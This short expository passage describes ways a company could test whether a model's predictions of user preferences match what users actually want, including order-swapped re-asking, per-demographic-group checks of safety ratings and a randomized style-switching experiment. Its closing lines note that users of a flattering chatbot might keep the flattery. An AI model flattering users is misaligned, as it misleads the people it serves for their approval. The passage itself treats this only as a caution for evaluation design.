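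To test consistency, the company could ask users again after a few weeks with the answers in the opposite order. If a user picks the short answer both times, the order probably didn't determine the choice. But the user may just have a habit of skimming, and switching to the longer answer may be sensible if they now need the calculation for an audit. Asking people to explain a choice is a weaker check, since when researchers secretly swapped in an answer people had rejected, many defended it.

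When a model judges on behalf of many people, the company can check each group separately. Omar and colleagues did this with ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four models passed when the researchers drew on all the raters, but only one passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

The company could test users' ratings against the style they later endorse. It would find users whose stated preference differs from the model's prediction, then randomly give half of them the style they asked for and the other half the predicted one. After a month, it would let everyone switch, without reminding them what they had chosen. If users given the style they asked for keep it more often than the others keep theirs, the ratings contained information that the model's predictions lacked.

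Users may keep a style even if it wasn't the right one. Some people will keep whatever they are used to, and most users of a flattering chatbot might keep the flattery.
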